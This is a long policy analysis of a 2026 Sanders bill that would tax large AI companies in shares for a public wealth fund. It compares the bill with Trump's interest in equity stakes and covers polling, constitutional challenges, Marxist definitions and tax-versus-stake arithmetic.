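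### Why Sanders thinks the public should own half

Sanders set out his reasons in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which the New York Times ran shortly before he published the bill. He argues that companies built AI from books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations that other people produced over generations, and that it did not come out of Sam Altman's head or Elon Musk's imagination. The companies mostly took this material without permission or payment, so in his view the work of millions of people "has essentially been stolen". He concludes that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.

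One objection to this argument is that if a debt to human knowledge justified taking half of OpenAI, it would also justify taking half of any drug company or film studio. As the Washington Examiner article points out, everything people make draws on what earlier people knew, including Sanders's three houses, and nobody thinks that entitles the public to take one of his houses.

Supporters of the bill reasonably reply that a builder relies on general knowledge, while an AI company copies millions of particular works and trains its model on them. The People's Policy Project argues that these works are an input like any other, which the companies did not produce, and that the companies get a windfall if they don't pay for it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the models would be worthless without the public's data. They would pay everyone, not just authors, because the companies also harvested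 ordinary people's conversations, faces and voices, to which everyone has an equal claim.

The reply does distinguish a chatbot from a house, and it supports a claim to payment, but it doesn't show that the payment should be half the company. The models would be just as worthless without chips, electricity and engineers, so the fact that an input is indispensable doesn't determine what share its suppliers deserve. The argument also applies poorly to the bill, because most of the $7 trillion has to come from companies such as Nvidia and builders of robots or data centres, which don't make their products out of people's writing. And if AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, as Sanders writes, it is odd to pay only Americans.

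Sanders compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska, which invest oil revenue. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The US government has never owned the books and conversations used to train AI models. Much of that material belongs to particular authors, who might reasonably prefer to be paid themselves.

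Sanders also makes an argument about power, which explains the bill better. He thinks that a handful of billionaires should not decide how a technology this important develops, and that the public needs votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. This gives him a reason to include chipmakers, since anyone who controls the supply of chips can slow AI down, and to ask for half, because a holder of 5% can't block much. Bloomberg considers slower progress a drawback of public ownership, but for Sanders it is part of the purpose. In the press release he says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that the tax would probably delay AI, by discouraging investment and by giving the public a say, but they consider the delay a smaller harm than AI's present and growing ones.

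The bill's opening section overstates its support from industry leaders. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, but not one holding half of OpenAI's shares. Anthropic listed a sovereign wealth fund as an option without endorsing it. Musk called for the government to send people cheques, which doesn't require it to own anything.

### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Washington Examiner article calls the tax a euphemism for confiscation and notes that Sanders offers no compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to sue on this ground. They answer that a tax is not a taking, since the government may collect property without paying for it if it uses the proceeds for the general welfare. They also argue that issuing new shares lets existing shareholders keep their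 shares and only dilutes the value of those shares.

They acknowledge the weak point in their argument, which is that no court has decided whether a demand for shares is a tax or a taking. Courts have tended to treat a demand for interchangeable assets, such as money, as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. The nearest precedent is a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the court regarded as "ordinary articles of commerce". A judge might well distinguish oyster shells, which are largely interchangeable, from half the votes in OpenAI.

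A second challenge could come from the rule that Congress must apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be close to impossible for this tax. The bill calls its tax an excise, which is exempt from the rule. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that its economic effect would probably resemble that of a property tax, and opponents would argue that this makes it a direct tax.

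### Progress in Congress

U.S. Senate records list the bill as S. 4825, introduced on 18 June 2026. It had no cosponsors when The Center Square checked the next day, although Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) claim in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), showed in August that the bill had not advanced since going to committee on the day Sanders introduced it. According to Roll Call, it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. A court is therefore unlikely to hear a challenge to it soon.

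On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a more drastic bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti also considered that bill unlikely to pass. S. 4825 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

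## How far Trump and Sanders agree, and whether either plan is socialist

Bloomberg presents Trump and Sanders as reaching the same bad idea from opposite ends of the political spectrum. Trump himself said in early June that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. The table compares what each has put forward. Trump has published no plan, so his column draws on his remarks, his cabinet's discussions and the OpenAI offer.

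| | Trump | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | No figure; OpenAI reportedly offered 5% | 50% of each AI business |
| Compulsion | Companies agree to give shares | A tax that companies pay in shares |
| Votes and board seats | Not specified | About half the votes, and directors to match |
| Holder | Undecided: a state fund or individual accounts | A Treasury fund under a seven-member commission |
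| Payout | "We'll see" | Up to 5% of the fund a year, if Congress agrees |
| Stated purpose | Americans share in AI's success and like it better | Americans share the wealth and can block harmful decisions |

Trump and Sanders agree that the public should hold shares in AI companies and that some of the money should reach ordinary people. That is a departure for a Republican president, whose party has long objected to the government "picking winners and losers". On the other points in the table, they either differ or Trump hasn't said what he wants.

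Axios puts the difference down to motive, with Sanders acting as a populist and Trump as a dealmaker looking for profit. That is only partly right, since Trump also had a political reason, which was his hope that shares would make people like AI better. Axios is more convincing on incentives. It calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so even a small stake would give the government a reason to help the company grow. This suits Trump, who has mostly wanted to leave AI companies alone. Sanders wants shares partly so that the public can slow the companies down, so he and Trump would probably vote against each other on most important decisions if they sat on the same board.

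Trump and Sanders therefore differ most on control, although only Sanders has committed himself to a position on it. They would differ less if Trump asked for a golden share, which carries a veto.

In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats the two proposals as a single plan because a government that shares in profits "inevitably" ends up sharing in decisions. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a government with non-voting shares would need another source of influence. But the government has plenty, as the think tank points out, because it is also the AI industry's regulator, customer and military partner.

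The Cato Institute makes a better argument, which doesn't require Trump and Sanders to agree. It says their instincts differ, but that Trump's earlier stakes in companies such as Intel set a precedent that Sanders is now trying to use more openly. Any voting shares Trump accepted would also pass to his successors, who might want to use them as Sanders does.

### Who objected

When Bloomberg complains of "little criticism of their party comrades", attacks from the other side don't count against him, and neither do attacks from people who belong to neither party. That rules out a good deal of what critics published in June and July. (Sanders himself is an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, so "party comrades" is a little loose.)

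David Sacks looks like the clearest exception, but the timing weakens the example. He posted his objection on 5 June, and Trump praised the idea to reporters later that day, according to Ma. Sacks named Sanders, not Trump, and wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives, who he thought had scared the public about job losses without ever explaining the benefits. He did not support it because he thought nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. That objection applies to Trump's idea too, and NOTUS had reported the administration's talks the day before his post. Still, Sacks was criticising a senator from the other side, and Axios thought he was partly worried about what Democrats might do with the shares once they were back in power.

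Three days later, Adam Thierer rejected both versions in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. Thierer argues that all such proposals assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He would address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone, which is close to what Bloomberg proposed six weeks later.

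Mike Masnick, who runs the technology policy blog Techdirt, is angrier about the hypocrisy than about the economics. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he attacks Trump's supporters for calling Democrats communists while taking up what he calls "a genuinely terrible socialist idea". He is especially hard on AI investors such as Marc Andreessen, who fought President Biden's mild AI policies as an attack on the industry but said nothing when Trump wanted a stake in it. Masnick overreaches when he describes Trump as saying "gimme 5%", since the figure reportedly came from OpenAI. He also overreaches in writing that Trump's demands are far worse than anything a Democrat has proposed, which is true only if Sanders isn't counted as a Democrat.

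Some of the criticism of Sanders came from people who share his aims. Bruce Schneier, for example, objects in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' valuations. He doesn't oppose a public fund or even the taking of AI shares outright, but he thinks there are better ways to get what Sanders wants. Others on the left were warmer towards public stakes. Four days after Bloomberg's column, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argued in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, that critics were overlooking the "civic dividends" of government stakes in major companies.

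The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis criticised her own side when she called the administration's idea a "head-scratcher", but one senator's remark is still consistent with "little criticism". The Sanders bill's early lack of cosponsors doesn't show whether other Democrats supported or opposed it, since senators decline to sign bills for many reasons. Still, "both parties" is a generous description of a bill with one sponsor and a president who hadn't settled on a plan.

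### What voters think

Voters in the two parties are closer together than their politicians, but how many of them support public stakes depends heavily on the question. Verasight and Narrative Strategies both asked about a proposal like the Sanders bill in the same week of June 2026. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults, and the question named Sanders for half of them and only "a Senator" for the other half. Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters. CNBC asked about government stakes in companies generally, in a poll that Opinion Today (2026) summarised the day after Bloomberg's column. Napolitan News Service did too in its *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), and also asked about the Intel deal.

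| Poll | Subject of the question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, unnamed senator | AI companies must transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public" | 69% | 32% | No such option |
| Verasight, Sanders named | The same | 64% | 36% | No such option |
| Narrative Strategies | "The federal government" must receive 50% of some leading AI companies when they go public | 41% | 35% | 23% |
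| CNBC | Whether it is appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Napolitan, August 2025 | Whether a significant federal stake in a private company is appropriate | 23% | 56% | 20% |
| Napolitan, August 2025 | 10% of Intel in return for about $9 billion in grants | 43% | 38% | 19% |

Support for a 50% stake was 28 points higher in the first Verasight question than in the Narrative Strategies poll. Nearly half of the gap could be because Verasight didn't offer a "not sure" option. If the undecided voters in the Narrative Strategies poll had split like everyone else, 54% would have been in favour. Much of the rest may come from the owner each question named, since "the American public" sounds much friendlier than "the federal government". The comparison is rough because the samples also differed, and Narrative Strategies recruited its voters online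 by quota rather than at random.

Schena (2026) writes that about seven in ten Americans said in a June survey that companies should hand half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, which he describes as "a government-run fund". That is probably the Verasight poll, but Verasight didn't tell respondents that the government would run the fund. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would be government-run, in that presidential appointees would cast its votes, but the public would be the beneficiary.

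Similarly, only 23% of voters in the Napolitan poll thought a significant federal stake in a private company was appropriate, but 43% of the same voters favoured the Intel deal. People seem to dislike the principle of government ownership, which Bloomberg's column is mostly about, but mind it less when they hear what the public gets and at what price.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer when no sponsor was named. Naming Sanders cut Republican support to 48%. Narrative Strategies found nearly equal support in the two parties, with 41% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans in favour. So Bloomberg has some reason to fear that the idea could pass one day, whatever Congress thinks of it now.

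Bloomberg may find more encouragement in polls that included a tax option. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, and only the youngest leaned towards ownership stakes and similar measures. In early June, before the Sanders bill's text came out, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose any of seven policies, which did not include public ownership. The most popular, at about 40%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay every American a dividend. Bloomberg also prefers taxing the companies to government ownership, but he wants to spend the revenue on schools, training and the safety net rather than on the cash payments these respondents favoured.

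Many Americans also share his suspicion of the companies. In Verasight's later June survey, 43% thought that AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public. Verasight asked about regulation, not gifts of shares, but Bloomberg makes much the same complaint about the OpenAI offer.

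### Shares, nationalisation and socialism

Bloomberg gives no argument for why Marx would be pleased, and the reference is mostly a joke. But many people in this debate use "socialism" and "nationalisation" seriously, and they mean very different things by them.

A minority stake is less than half of a company's shares, and the OpenAI offer is a small minority stake. Nationalisation means the state takes both ownership and control of a company or a whole industry. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier supports nationalising the two companies as government agencies if investors give up on them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also wants the state to take over, because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with.

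State capitalism is a looser term that usually describes an economy in which companies still hire workers and sell for profit, but the state owns or steers many of them for its own ends. China is the standard example. A fund can pay citizens a dividend without the state steering any companies, as in Alaska, which pays one without running an oil company.

Thierer's terms blur these differences. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation. By that definition, giving the government 5% of OpenAI would be soft nationalisation even if the shares carried no votes. The label makes it harder to say what is wrong with the Sanders bill in particular.

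Socialists usually take social ownership to mean that workers or the public at large control an enterprise as well as benefit from it, and many deny that government ownership is enough. Michael Harrington, who founded the Democratic Socialists of America, used to say that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part was to socialise it. Harold Meyerson, a democratic socialist and an editor at The American Prospect, quotes the line in criticising Trump.

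### What Marx and Engels wrote

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels did call for state ownership. *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) ends its second chapter with ten measures for the most advanced countries, including a national bank with a monopoly of credit, state control of communication and transport, and more state-owned factories. If AI companies are speech platforms, as Bloomberg says, he could cite the measure on communication.

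But in the *Manifesto* these measures come after a revolution. The workers win political power and then use it to take capital from its owners by degrees, and the state that holds the capital is the working class organised as the rulers. That is very different from a Republican administration accepting a gift of shares from OpenAI. Appearing on the list also doesn't make a policy Marxist. The list includes a heavy progressive income tax and free schooling for all children, which are somewhat similar to Bloomberg's own wish to fix the tax code and spend the proceeds on education.

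In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels rejected as ridiculous the idea that any state ownership is socialist. Some people had begun to make that claim as Otto von Bismarck, the conservative German chancellor, bought up railways for the state. Engels wrote in a footnote that if a state tobacco monopoly was socialist, then Napoleon and Metternich, the Austrian statesman who spent decades putting down revolutions, were among the founders of socialism. He argued that when a state takes over an industry, it becomes the "national capitalist" and the workers go on working for wages. He concluded that "State-ownership of the productive forces is not the solution of the conflict".

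But Engels saw some value in state ownership. In the same sentence he says that it contains the technical conditions for a solution, and in the footnote he allows that even a takeover by the existing state can be a step forward, provided that the industry has outgrown what private companies can manage. So he might have seen some promise in nationalising a giant industry. It is hard to see what he would have found in a 5% stake in OpenAI, which would make the state one more shareholder that gains when the price rises. Marx would have objected even more to Bessent's idea of putting the shares into Trump Accounts, because they would become the private property of individual children.

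### Louis XIV and the Sanders bill

Meyerson agrees that Trump's version has nothing to do with Marx. He thinks Trump wants stakes in companies out of a need to control what is around him, look like the winner of every deal and put his name on things. He calls this "self-magnifying socialism" and traces it to Louis XIV, the French king who supposedly said that he was the state. Much of this is speculation about Trump's character by a political opponent. The useful part of the argument is that if a president negotiates stakes company by company, without an act of Congress specifying who votes the shares and for what purpose, any power that comes with them is personal to the president. Sanders wants public oversight because regulation may not keep up with AI, a concern that Meyerson notes Trump has never raised.

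Bloomberg's label suits the Sanders bill much better. The bill would take half of each company without paying for it, and the *Manifesto* says that a workers' government would have to begin with "despotic inroads on the rights of property". It covers chips, data centres and robots, which are literally means of production. The public's directors would put worker welfare and safety ahead of profit. Sanders, who calls himself a socialist, argues that millions of people did the work that went into AI and a few owners kept the proceeds, which resembles Marx's theory that profit comes from work that owners don't pay for.

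*The Government Should Not Own the Means of Production in America*, in the conservative American Spectator, argues that taking over the means of production would now mean taking from most Americans, because they own stock, whereas in Marx's time it meant taking from a few industrialists. This is a fair objection to a bill that dilutes every shareholder, but a weaker one to the OpenAI offer, because OpenAI had not yet listed its shares in July.

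Even so, the Sanders bill would leave half of each company in private hands and keep the companies competing with one another. Their employees would still work for wages, and the public's dividend would depend on the companies' profits from that work. Marx and Engels wanted to abolish this system, whereas Sanders wants the public to have a half share in it. It is therefore accurate to call the bill democratic socialist, but a stretch to call it Marxist.

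Sanders's plan has more trouble meeting Harrington's test than Meyerson acknowledges. If Congress had passed his bill in the summer of 2026, Trump would have used lists from Republican leaders to choose who cast half the votes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Trump had never asked for nearly that much power over the companies.

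## Whether the public needs shares to gain from AI

Bloomberg first argues, in reply to Trump, that Americans don't need to own part of the AI companies to benefit from them. He says people already gain as users of AI, growth will bring jobs and tax revenue, and profits will spread when the companies list their shares. If the companies still pay too little, he says, Congress can change the tax code.

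### What users gain

Bloomberg is right that people can gain from a company without owning any of it. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 is $30 a month better off. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and it doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Competition increases it by pushing prices down, so a market with many AI companies might benefit users more than a market with a few big companies partly owned by the public. People can also gain without using AI themselves, for instance when a bank's software catches a thief using their card.

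The gains are uneven, though. One in four American workers used generative AI, according to MEXC's *Federal Reserve household report*, a summary of the central bank's survey of household finances in 2025. For a paper published in February 2026, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Companies that sell AI were doing much better. In October, International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) linked to a forecast that third-quarter profits at S&P 500 companies would rise by more than 30%, with "AI giants" dominating the growth.

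The public can gain from AI without owning shares, but that doesn't fully answer Trump, who was talking about money. Someone who has lost a job to AI still needs money for rent, even with access to a cheap chatbot. The point doesn't answer Sanders either, because if a company owes an author something for training its model on her books, it still owes her if she enjoys using the model.

### Growth, jobs and revenue

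Recent figures are consistent with Bloomberg's forecast of growth, new jobs and more tax revenue, but they give it little support. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that the economy grew by about 2.5% a year in that period, while unemployment rose from 3.7% to 4.2%. Median family income rose 7% after inflation and average income fell 6%, so income inequality narrowed slightly. However, each survey asks about the previous year's income, so the income figures run from 2021 to 2024 and cover little of the AI boom.

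Wealth followed a different pattern. The median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31% to $3.6 million, while the youngest families became poorer, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). The article attributes much of the gain at the top to the stock market.

The economist Nouriel Roubini, who was among the first to predict the 2008 financial crash, expects far more growth than Bloomberg does but still thinks the government will have to share out the gains. In *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*, Ma (2026) reports for Fortune on an interview Roubini gave to Bloomberg's own television channel three days before the column came out. He forecast that annual growth would reach 2% to 4% by the end of the decade, 6% by 2040 and 10% by 2050, but he also thinks AI and robots will replace a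 large part of the workforce over the next 20 to 25 years. He considers it inevitable that the government will either tax the winners afterwards and pay everyone a basic income, or take a fraction of the big technology firms beforehand, an option he calls "some form of socialism".

Nobody can forecast growth in 2050 with much confidence, and Roubini treats a possible loss of jobs as certain with little argument. But his argument shows that Bloomberg assumes growth will reach people as wages. The government also depends on wages, since most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's pay and other personal income, and only about a tenth from taxes on company profits.

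Suppose a company replaces some of its workers with AI and saves $100 in wages, plus $7.65 in employer payroll tax. The government had been collecting $15.30 in payroll tax, half of it from the workers, and $12 in income tax if they were in the 12% bracket, for a total of $27.30. If the whole $107.65 becomes profit, a 21% tax on it raises $22.61. The government is $4.69 worse off, before counting any tax that shareholders pay on their dividends, and it may have some unemployed people to support. For the government to break even, the company would have to make $130 of extra profit for every $100 it stopped paying in wages. AI could be productive enough for that, but growth alone doesn't guarantee it.

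Roubini gave no figure for his basic income, but $1,000 a month for each of 340 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. To raise that much from a 21% tax, the government would need $19.4 trillion of taxable profits.

### Who would own the listed companies

Bloomberg writes that as AI companies go public, "their profits will be diffused even more broadly". OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private when he wrote. Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to go public, and OpenAI hoped to list as early as September, according to WSWS (2026), a socialist news site that opposes the Sanders bill. Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that OpenAI also filed confidentially in June. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft prospectus before investors see it, and the company can still decide not to list. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company,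 was publicly traded by October. An International Business Times headline that month said its shares were falling as it considered borrowing $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips for AI.

A listing lets the public buy shares that were previously available mainly to employees, funds and rich investors, but it doesn't give anyone the money to buy them. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of American corporate equities and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to Federal Reserve figures that International Business Times reported. The bottom half held 0.6%.

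The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* had put the bottom half's share at 1.1% a quarter earlier. A fall of that size in three months is unlikely, so the Federal Reserve probably revised its estimates. The families between the middle and the top tenth are perhaps more relevant to Bloomberg's claim, since they are the ones with savings to invest. The Federal Reserve's matching series put their share at 11.6% in early 2026, down from 17.2% in 1989 and a peak of 21.2% in 2002. That left about 87% for the richest tenth. Ownership became more concentrated over those decades even though many large companies listed their shares.

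These figures make ownership look somewhat more concentrated than it is. A note to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* explains that they include shares in private companies, and rich families own a lot of those. They also leave out pensions, which are spread much more evenly. The top 1% hold about 12% of the money in defined-contribution plans such as the 401(k), if you add the top 0.1%'s share to the figure for the rest of the group in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*. Their share of traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income in retirement, is less than 7%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements* and its companion for the top 0.1%. But a retiree with a fixed pension gets the same cheque however well the fund's AI shares do. The gain mostly goes to the employer, who has to pay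 less into the fund.

The American Spectator claims that more than 60% of Americans own stock, which is a little high. The Federal Reserve's survey found that 56% of families owned stock in 2025, directly or through funds or retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% owned individual shares directly, according to Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, though that was still more than the 15.2% in 2019. The median direct owner held $30,000 in shares, but a few very large portfolios raised the average to $524,300.

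A public stake would spread ownership more widely than a listing would. If OpenAI's shares were distributed like other American equities, the bottom half of households would own 0.6% of the company. If the public held 5% and everyone had an equal claim on it, the bottom half would have a claim on 2.5%, about four times as much. That is still more than twice the earlier estimate of 1.1%. Pensions would narrow the gap further, but Bloomberg's "even more broadly" overstates how widely the market spreads ownership, since nearly half of families own no stock.

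A listing also comes late in a company's growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, while it was still private, so anyone who buys shares at the listing gains only from any later rise in its value.

### What AI companies pay in tax

The federal tax on company profits is 21%, but many large companies pay less. For the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported a worldwide tax charge of $11.1 billion on $84 billion of profit, or 13.3%. OpenAI had no profit to tax. Internal projections that The Information reported in October 2024 showed it losing a total of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028 and turning a profit in 2029.

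Losses also reduce a company's tax after it becomes profitable, because it can use them to offset up to 80% of each later year's taxable profit. Suppose a company has accumulated $44 billion in losses and then earns $20 billion a year. In each of the first two years, it deducts $16 billion and pays $840 million in tax on the remaining $4 billion. In the third year, it deducts the last $12 billion and pays $1.68 billion. Over the three years, it pays $3.36 billion on $60 billion of profit, or 5.6%.

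Without this rule, a company that lost $44 billion and then earned $44 billion would owe tax despite having made nothing overall. Fast-growing companies also benefit from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. This only postpones tax, since they can't deduct the same chips again later, but a company that buys more chips every year can keep postponing it.

The public already collects some tax revenue from AI. OpenAI's employees pay income tax on their salaries and shares, and Nvidia pays tax on what it earns from selling chips to AI companies. But OpenAI's investors owe no tax on the rise in its value until they sell.

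### A profit tax as a silent stake

Schrager objects to the government taking an "explicit stake" in AI firms. The government already has an implicit stake, because it taxes their profits. If a company makes $100 of profit, a 21% tax gives the government $21. If the government instead charged no tax and owned 21% of the company in non-voting shares, it would also receive $21, provided the company paid out all its profit as dividends. The other owners would be left with $79 either way.

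The table shows how the state and the other owners would divide $100 of profit under different arrangements. The shares earn part of the after-tax profit, all of which the company again pays out.

| Arrangement | The state | Other owners |
|---|---|---|
| 21% tax, no shares | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| 21% stake, no tax | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| 21% tax and a 5% stake | $24.95 | $75.05 |
| 28% tax, no shares | $28.00 | $72.00 |
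| 21% tax and a 50% stake | $60.50 | $39.50 |

Accepting the OpenAI offer would therefore bring in about as much from each dollar of profit as raising OpenAI's tax rate by four percentage points. Congress could easily pass that increase and apply it to every profitable company without their consent, which is good evidence for Bloomberg's position. But matching the Sanders bill would take a tax rate of 60.5%, which no Congress is likely to pass.

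The government's implicit stake may already be worth much more than the one OpenAI offered. OpenAI's $850 billion valuation reflects the profits investors expect after tax. If the company paid the full 21% tax on all its profits, the government's implicit stake would be worth $226 billion today, more than five times as much as 5% of the shares. Even at Nvidia's 13.3% rate, it would be worth $130 billion. These figures assume that OpenAI will make the profits investors expect and that its taxable profits will be as large as those it reports to shareholders.

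Companies often avoid paying the full 21% US corporate tax on all their profits. A company that earns $100 can move $60 to a subsidiary in a low-tax country by letting the subsidiary own the rights to its software and charge for their use. The full 21% then applies only to the remaining $40 and raises $8.40. The United States also taxes the foreign profit, but at a lower rate. Moving profits to a subsidiary doesn't hurt shareholders the way it hurts the government, because someone who owns 5% of the parent company also owns 5% of the subsidiary.

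Shares can also gain value before a company makes any profit. If a company that has never made a profit rises in value from $100 billion to $300 billion, a profit tax raises nothing, while a 5% stake grows from $5 billion to $15 billion.

But the stake can fall back to $5 billion, or to nothing. Schneier doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic will be worth much as listed companies, and expects them to collapse if investors come to agree with him. Americans are already heavily exposed to that risk, since shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A crash in AI shares would reduce both people's savings and tax revenue, and a public fund full of AI shares would lose value just when the government needed the money.

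Another advantage of a tax, which supporters of public stakes rarely mention, is that the government collects it in cash even if the company pays no dividend. A small shareholder has to wait for the directors to declare one.

However, a tax would give the public no votes in the companies. Wilkins and Tucker argue that the debate is really about democracy, and ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" as a handful of companies remake workplaces and public discussion. For them, a tax would be a poor substitute for a stake even if it raised as much money. Bloomberg would count the lack of votes as a reason to prefer the tax.

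### Other ways to share the gains

Users gain from AI under the current tax code. The rest of Bloomberg's case depends on changes that Congress hasn't made. Growth may reduce tax revenue if profits replace wages, stock market listings mostly benefit people who can already afford shares, and a growing company can put off most of its tax for years. Bloomberg was more specific about taxes in his 2020 presidential campaign, when he proposed raising the corporate rate to 28% and taxing capital gains like ordinary income for people earning more than $1 million a year.

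At 28%, the government would get more from each dollar of OpenAI's profit than the 5% offer would add, but it would still get nothing while the company was losing money. Investors in a loss-making company can owe capital gains tax, but only when they sell. A founder whose shares have risen by $10 billion can borrow against them and never sell. When the founder dies, the heirs owe no income tax on the gain, because the law treats them as having acquired the shares at their price at the time of death.

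A tax on the use of AI would raise money from the start. Altman has proposed taxing robots to help pay for a basic income, and in 2025 Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of what a company earns each time someone uses its model could go to the government. A company with $20 billion of sales would owe $600 million, even if it made a loss. But because the tax would be based on sales rather than profit, a company with $5 of profit on $100 of sales would owe $3, or 60% of its profit, and would probably raise its prices. Users would then lose some of the gains that Bloomberg says they already have.

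The government could also give shares to individuals, as Bessent wants to do through Trump Accounts and as Anthropic has suggested doing for all Americans. This would spread ownership directly, but poor people would have the most reason to sell early. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Locking the accounts for years would prevent early sales, but it would also leave people without the money when they needed it.

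A basic income paid from taxes, the first of Roubini's two options, avoids that problem because there is nothing to sell. But Congress has to keep voting for it, over the opposition of companies and owners who may by then be richer and more powerful than any before them. The economist Noreena Hertz (2026) makes a similar complaint about technology leaders who favour such payments: "They keep the means of production, and we get allowances." She wants the public to share control as well as income. In the version of her essay that Arab News ran, she points out that Altman wants governments to "socialize only the returns". Altman has since backed away from the idea of a guaranteed income, according to Ma.

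The economist Dean Baker has long proposed combining the tax with the stake. Companies would give the government non-voting shares instead of paying corporate income tax, and it would receive the same dividend per share as other shareholders. Companies could no longer cheat the government by moving profits abroad, because they could not withhold its dividend without withholding everyone else's. The government could not use its shares to interfere, because they would carry no votes. But it would get no money until a company chose to pay its shareholders, and it would still profit whenever its own decisions raised the share price.

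## When the regulator is also a shareholder

Bloomberg's case against public ownership centres on the government profiting from its own decisions, which it would do even under Baker's plan. But he says little about how owning shares would corrupt regulation.

The argument seems to be that if the government owns shares in an AI company, officials have a financial reason to decide in the company's favour, because the shares' value depends partly on their decisions. These include which models the company may release, which countries it may sell to and whether it may buy a competitor. The company's managers would then spend more time cultivating officials, and managers at other companies would try to do the same. As a result, a company with a better product might lose to one with better connections.

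Governments don't always act in their financial interest. For example, they collect tobacco taxes but still discourage smoking. Bloomberg's argument therefore depends on how large the government's financial interest is and who would bear the loss.

### What a safety rule would cost

If a safety rule cut the value of a $3 trillion company by 10%, the Treasury would lose $6 billion on a 2% stake, the size Axios used as an example. That is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending. But the government would lose money on such a rule even without shares, because its tax on profits gives it an implicit stake in the company. The table compares these losses.

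| The government's interest in a $3 trillion company | Value | Loss if the company's value falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 21% profit tax, with no shares | $797 billion | $80 billion |
| 2% of the shares | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| 5% of the shares | $150 billion | $15 billion |
| 50% of the shares | $1,500 billion | $150 billion |

The first row assumes the company pays the full 21% on all its profits. At Nvidia's rate of 13.3%, the tax loss would be $46 billion. Either way, a 2% stake adds little to the interest the government already has. This is awkward for Bloomberg because he wants Congress to collect any shortfall through the tax code. The 28% rate he proposed in 2020 would raise the tax loss from $80 billion to $106 billion, a bigger increase than a 5% stake would cause.

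Bloomberg could reply that a tax doesn't give the government a reason to favour one AI company over another. If customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and both companies are profitable, OpenAI pays less tax and Anthropic pays more. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money.

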